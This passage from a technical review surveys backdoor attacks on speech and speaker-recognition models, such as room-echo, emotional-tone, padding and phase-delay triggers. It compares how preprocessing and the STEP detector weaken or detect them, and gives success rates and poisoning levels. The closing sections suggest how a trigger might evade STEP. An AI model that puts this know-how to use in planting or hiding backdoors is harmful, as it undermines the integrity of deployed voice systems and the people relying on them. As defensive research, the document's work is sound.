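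Experiments on images support this. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, found that even moderate JPEG compression at inference reduced their attack's success rate to almost zero. After they added compressed versions of the poisoned images to the training data, the success rate stayed above 80% at compression levels that reduced benign accuracy by about 10%. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, found the same contrast, with compression reducing attack success to below 10% when the training data included no compressed copies.

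The extra tolerance can come with a lower attack success rate on uncompressed pictures when the attacker has poisoned very little data. The table gives Hammoud and Ghanem's success rates on uncompressed pictures, with each cell showing the rate for training without compressed versions, then with them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain everyday pictures, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Share of data poisoned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
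|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 72.3% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 75.3% | 89.6% / 74.1% |
| 1% | 99.4% / 96.5% | 99.0% / 99.2% | 98.6% / 86.4% |
| 3% | 99.8% / 99.3% | 99.9% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 98.4% |

With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the model probably had too few examples to learn several versions of the trigger well. At 3%, the loss was negligible. Augmentation might therefore weaken a backdoor planted with very few recordings, but relying on this would be risky because many of the audio attacks described here poison 5% or more.

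The effect should be quite different when the augmentation resembles the trigger. For example, padding is a common augmentation and also the trigger in PaddingBack, which *Evil Operation* (2023) introduced. If a developer pads ordinary recordings and keeps their correct labels, the model trains on examples that contradict the attacker's rule.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5% of the recordings with a padding trigger, and the developer adds the same padding to a tenth of the rest. Of every 100 recordings, 5 padded ones have the attacker's label and 9.5 have the correct one. If the model can recognise the speakers, its best guess for a padded recording is the correct name, with a probability of about 66%. In this simple calculation, the developer needs to pad only slightly more than 5% of the ordinary recordings to make the correct name the more likely label, though the padding has to be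 similar enough to the trigger for the model to confuse the two.

Codec augmentation could likewise disable a backdoor triggered by compression in general, but it could also make a backdoor triggered by a siren or a voice more likely to work over a phone call. It would work against CBA only to the extent that ordinary compressed recordings resemble the optimised triggers.

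## Can ordinary preprocessing serve as a defence?

A company that buys a speech model usually cannot inspect its training data, but it can alter every recording before the model receives it. Filtering, resampling, rounding the samples more coarsely or rebuilding the sound from its mel features takes a few lines of code and little computing time. The company does not need to know what the trigger is or whether the model has a backdoor. These changes stop some attacks. Resampling to 16,000 Hz removes an ultrasonic tone, and Wang and colleagues report that low-pass filtering and resampling neutralise TrojanModel, an attack on transcription that uses a mathematically optimised trigger.

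The main drawback is that preprocessing can cause mistakes on clean recordings, and nearly all recordings are clean. Xin and Lv trained a network to remove triggers. When the trigger was an environmental sound, the network stopped almost every attack on one model but lowered benign accuracy by 10.6 points. If one recording in 10,000 contains the trigger, the network causes about 1,060 extra mistakes for each attack it prevents. It is therefore worth using only if an attack does roughly 1,100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which could be true at a bank but is very unlikely for a speaker that plays music.

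Preprocessing may also miss triggers that are part of the speech. Krčo and colleagues argue that such attacks withstand input filters for this reason, but in their own results a telephone filter nearly disabled the backdoor in one copy of their model. Because the standard operations are public, attackers can also test triggers against them and plant one that works.

### A room's echo as the trigger

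*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four operations on TrojanRoom, an attack whose trigger is the echo of a particular room, so the attacker only has to speak there and plays no sound. The researchers estimated each room's echo from details such as its dimensions and surface materials, then added the simulated echo to the poisoned recordings. These recordings do not stand out because simulated echoes are a common form of data augmentation. The backdoor responds only to one chosen class of speech, such as a single command, so that other people in the room are less likely to trigger it. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on spoken commands and more than 97% on speaker recognition.

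An echo adds delayed, weaker copies of the speech to the original. In symbols, the room turns the speech x into h ∗ x, where h lists the delays and strengths of the copies and ∗ stands for adding them up. A filter g works in the same way, and the order of two such operations makes no difference:

g ∗ (h ∗ x) = h ∗ (g ∗ x)

Filtering a recording that contains the echo gives the same result as filtering the clean speech and then adding the whole echo, so a band-pass filter leaves the echo intact at every frequency it lets through. The same is true of the delay in GDBack, because that trigger is also a filter.

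Chen and colleagues show most of their results only as curves. The table gives the settings and the figures they state.

| Operation | Settings, mildest to harshest | Attack success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 0–8,000 Hz to 500–3,000 Hz | above 75% for commands, 99% for speakers | no figures stated |
| Resampling and back | 16,000 to 2,000 Hz | falls | falls too |
| Requantisation | 16 to 4 bits | falls | falls too |
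| Rebuilding from mel features | 100 to 20 bands | down to 73.25% for commands, little change for speakers | no figures stated |

Coarser rounding removes the quiet end of the echo first. Rounding to 8 bits sets every sample below 1/256 of the maximum to zero, and rounding to 4 bits does the same to every sample below 1/16. In one of the five rooms, sound takes 1.29 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, so after a sound at full volume, 8-bit rounding would cut off the echo after about one second and 4-bit rounding after about half a second. Rounding also deletes equally quiet speech, which may explain why accuracy fell along with attack success.

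Much of the echo also survives in mel features because it keeps energy in a frequency band for dozens of 10-millisecond frames after a word ends.

The researchers also tried adaptive echo cancellation, which compares the recording with a clean copy of the speech and learns to subtract the difference. It weakened the attack considerably. Benign accuracy held steady in one test setup but fell sharply in another. A real device has no clean copy of what a person in the room is saying, so this defence does not work on live speech.

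The attack also weakened when the echo came from a different room. A backdoor for spoken commands responded only 36.7% to 68.8% of the time in rooms of similar size and materials, and usually much less often in dissimilar rooms. Adding an artificial echo to every recording might therefore disrupt this trigger better than filtering does, but Chen and colleagues did not test this defence.

### Emotional speech and quiet patterns

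Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBack*, used a speaker's emotional tone as the trigger. They took real recordings of people speaking with a particular emotion and relabelled them as the target speaker. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate reached 98.9%. They then tried three operations:

- Quantisation rounded each 16-bit sample to a multiple of a number q. If q is 256, a sample of 1,000 becomes 1,024 and a sample of 100 becomes 0.
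- Median filtering replaced each sample with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In the sequence 3, 4, 90, 5, 4, the filter replaces 90 with 4, so it is good at removing isolated spikes.
- Squeezing lowered the sampling rate and raised it again.

Schoof and colleagues define squeezing to 8,000 Hz as keeping every second sample and filling the gaps with zeros, without any filter. Frequencies above 4,000 Hz fold down, and the zeros create a mirror image of the lower frequencies, so a 1,000 Hz tone becomes two tones at 1,000 and 7,000 Hz. If the experiments followed this formula, they tested this distortion as much as the loss of high frequencies, and a proper resampler might do less damage.

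Quantisation worked best when the trigger was a neutral tone of voice. On ECAPA-TDNN with English speech and a female target, it cut the attack success rate from 94.11% to 11.78%. Benign accuracy was still 85.07%, so quantisation clearly disabled the trigger without breaking the model. But a neutral tone is an odd trigger for an attacker to choose, because most people talk that way most of the time and the model would keep mistaking them for the target. With sad or surprised speech as the trigger, quantisation sharply lowered benign accuracy without lowering attack success. Schoof and colleagues suggest this is because these emotions are more prominent in the sound. However, a damaged model that favours the target could produce the same figures, and they do not report how often the model identifies speech without the trigger as the target.

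Squeezing to 8,000 Hz worked best on ECAPA-TDNN with Chinese speech and a surprised tone, where attack success fell from about 86% to 39.08%, with benign accuracy at 85.28%. The effect was smaller on ResNet. Median filtering generally reduced attack success less than the other two operations did.

These are the best results from many combinations of model, language, emotion, target and setting. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot pick the right combination, and Schoof and colleagues conclude that the three operations are hardly effective in general. Pruning, which removes parts of the model that are inactive on clean recordings, worked better in their tests. It cut attack success by up to 41.4 percentage points with little loss of accuracy, but requires access to the model.

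Zhang and colleagues tested their quiet spectrogram trigger with 8-bit audio and with median filters covering 3 to 9 samples at a time. With the filters, attack success stayed between 96.75% and 98.94%, compared with 98.94% unfiltered, and benign accuracy stayed within about a point of its original 96.95%. The trigger therefore accounts for at least 92 points of the attack success rate in every case. This was an easy test, though, because the filters hardly affected recognition, and the smallest window, which should change the sound least, had the largest effect. The test also covered only one small model for spoken digits, in the version of the attack where the attacker controls training.

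### What newer tests add

In all three of these 2024 tests, researchers were evaluating their own attacks, so they had little reason to search for the preprocessing settings that would weaken those attacks most. The same is true of most of the newer tests, but those also cover other triggers and report the drawbacks of the preprocessing.

In 2025, Ye and colleagues tested their speed triggers with four operations, including the low-pass filter described earlier. A high-pass filter lowered benign accuracy to between 82.8% and 85.2%. Benign accuracy was about 91% after averaging neighbouring samples and after spectral gating, a form of noise reduction that turns down frequency bands when they are quiet. Attack success stayed above 99% throughout. After noise reduction, the trigger accounts for at least 89 percentage points of that rate, which is good evidence that ordinary noise suppression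 does not remove a change of speed.

Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 that simple smoothing can weaken even a backdoor that responds to clean speech. A median filter lowered the attack success rate from 99.4% to 68.0%, and a Gaussian filter, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring samples, lowered it to 71.2%. Speech quality on the PESQ scale fell by about 9% and 10% respectively. The Wiener filter described earlier reduced attack success more and speech quality less, but none of the filters came close to stopping the attack.

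In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues also tested phase jitter, which GDBack survived with almost no loss of accuracy. None of these newer experiments repeats the tests of requantisation or rebuilding audio from mel features, so the 2024 results are still the main evidence on both.

### Altering a recording to detect a trigger

STEP, which Wang and colleagues presented in March 2026, uses processing to find triggers rather than remove them. It makes 26 altered versions of a recording, runs each through the model and checks whether the predicted label changes. The defender doesn't need access to the model's internals or confidence scores.

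Fifteen of the versions mix the recording x with another one chosen at random:

αx + (1 − α)x_other

Fifteen versions mix the input with other recordings, using five random recordings at each of three values of α. Mixing obscures the speech, so the label of an ordinary recording should often change, while a strong trigger may still produce the attacker's label. The other eleven versions make milder changes, such as noise, added echo, echo removal, resampling, low-pass filtering or a different speed. A good model should tolerate these changes in ordinary speech, but they may stop a trigger from working.

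STEP learns from ordinary recordings how both kinds of alteration affect their labels. It then computes two anomaly scores for each new recording and combines them, giving more weight to the score that varies less among ordinary recordings. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, STEP flags the recording.

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on an x-vector model that distinguishes 251 speakers. They report the equal error rate, the rate of false alarms at the threshold where STEP misses the same share of triggered recordings. At an equal error rate of 5%, STEP catches 95% of triggered recordings and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. The table compares STEP with STRIP, an older detector that uses only mixing and needs the model's confidence scores.

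| Attack | Trigger | STEP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | constant tone | 0.51% | 0.77% |
| Natural | environmental sound | 0.31% | 0.12% |
| Ultrasonic | high-frequency tone | 0.06% | 0.52% |
| PBSM | raised pitch with a hidden tone | 8.47% | 14.51% |
| JingleBack | stylistic effects | 8.13% | 18.97% |
| EmoBack | emotional speech | 6.78% | 29.67% |
| TrojanRoom | room echo | 7.53% | 30.19% |
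| Average | | 4.54% | 13.54% |

With mixing alone, STEP can detect added sounds, but its equal error rates on emotional speech and room echo were 45.3% and 43.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only the milder changes, the rate was 6.6% on both, but 17.5% on the constant tone. Using mixing and the milder changes together was slightly worse than the milder changes alone on emotional speech and echo, but much better on the tone.

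Detection has an advantage over removal because the defender does not need to find one setting that disables the trigger and spares the speech. STEP only needs alterations to affect the labels of triggered recordings differently from those of ordinary recordings. It uses the altered copies only for this test, so they do not reduce the accuracy of the final answer.

A service can also combine the two approaches and process only suspicious recordings. Xin and Lv do this by running a mixing test before their trigger-removal network. With the environmental sound, the test flagged 1% of ordinary recordings and missed 1.5% of triggered ones. If the flagged recordings are typical, removing triggers only from them would lower benign accuracy by about 0.1 points on average, compared with 10.6 if every recording were processed. Attack success would be about 5.5% instead of 4.1%. If one recording in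 10,000 were triggered, the defence would do more good than harm when an attack was at least about 11 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, compared with 1,100 times if every recording were processed. On their second model, however, the same test missed 16.1% of triggered recordings.

### Where STEP may fail

An average false-alarm rate of 4.54% is high for everyday use. If a service received 10,000 recordings and only one contained a trigger, it would get about 454 false alarms. The service could set a stricter threshold, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many triggers STEP would then miss.

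STEP's equal error rate varied with the model. It was 3.6% with ECAPA-TDNN and 4.4% with an x-vector model for spoken commands, but 10.6% with a convolutional network for commands and 11.7% with a recurrent one. All the main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, far above the rates in most attacks described here. Backdoors trained at lower poisoning rates may be weaker and behave more like ordinary speech.

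In a loudspeaker test with three attacks and three phones, STEP detected every triggered recording on which the attack had worked, or 175 recordings based on the published success rates. Wang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for ordinary recordings played the same way. Playback through a loudspeaker might have been enough to make a recording look unusual, so the test does not show how well STEP would work in a real room.

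The "ultrasonic" result is also hard to interpret. LibriSpeech's sampling rate is too low to capture ultrasound, so the researchers must have upsampled the recordings or used a lower tone, but they do not say which.

It is uncertain, too, whether STEP really detects fragile triggers. For each kind of alteration, it uses a linear one-class support vector machine, a method that learns what ordinary examples look like. For the milder changes, the score is

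w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₁f₁₁

where each f is 1 if the label changed under that alteration and 0 if it did not. The method builds the weights w by adding up examples that contain only zeros and ones, so no weight can be negative. It flags low scores. As described, then, it can flag only recordings whose labels change unusually rarely, not those whose labels change unusually often. Unless the researchers transformed the data first, which they do not mention, STEP catches emotional speech and room echo because these triggers withstand mild processing better than ordinary speech does.

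Another of their results supports this reading. TeCo, a detector that also looks at how labels respond to distortion, ranked ordinary recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones on six of the seven attacks. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that its distortions disrupted ordinary speech more than they disrupted the triggers. They could settle the question by publishing how often each alteration changed the label for each attack, which would also directly test whether the triggers survive several common operations.

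STEP has not yet been tested against a trigger designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues argue that such a trigger would be difficult to design, because one that tolerates mild changes tends to dominate when recordings are mixed, which makes it detectable. But an attacker could aim for a trigger that responds to both mild changes and mixing much as ordinary speech does. STEP also does not yet cover transcription, where a small change to a recording can alter one word without removing the attacker's sentence. Comparing whole labels would not work there, so a detector would have to measure how much the transcript changed.

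### Operations and trigger families

The table shows the results of direct tests for each family of triggers, followed by the drawbacks of the processing. "Accuracy" is benign accuracy after processing. "Untested" means there is no known published result from a direct test, even if the outcome is predictable, as when audio containing an ultrasonic tone is resampled to 16,000 Hz.

| Trigger | Band-limiting filter | Resampling | Coarser quantisation | Median filter | Rebuilding from mel features | Noise suppression or speech detection |
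|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | removed; cost not reported | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Everyday sounds | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | often removed; accuracy 86% with a trained network, or word error rate up from 1% to 4% with speech detection |
| Quiet patterns and watermarks | watermark weakened; cost not reported | untested | pattern survives; almost no cost | pattern survives; almost no cost | untested | untested |
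| Padding | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Slow changes in loudness | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Phase delay (GDBack) | survives on RawNet3, accuracy 94%; unclear on two models, accuracy 13–14% | at least partly survives on RawNet3, accuracy 56%; unclear on two models, accuracy 10% | untested | untested | untested | untested |
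| Changed speed | survives; accuracy 67–85% | untested | untested | untested | untested | survives noise reduction; accuracy 90–91% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | attack mostly fails at 3,800 Hz; cost not reported | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Emotional speech | untested | weakened at best, accuracy 85%; varies by emotion and model | disabled at best, accuracy 85%; survives or unclear for other emotions | usually a small effect; some loss of accuracy | untested | untested |
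| A particular voice | weakened, with large differences between copies; cost not reported | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Room echo | largely survives; cost not stated | weakened; accuracy falls too | weakened; accuracy falls too | untested | largely survives; cost not stated | untested |
| Clean speech (speech-enhancement models) | survives; speech quality down 15% | untested | untested | weakened; quality down 9% | untested | weakened by a Wiener filter; quality down 4% |
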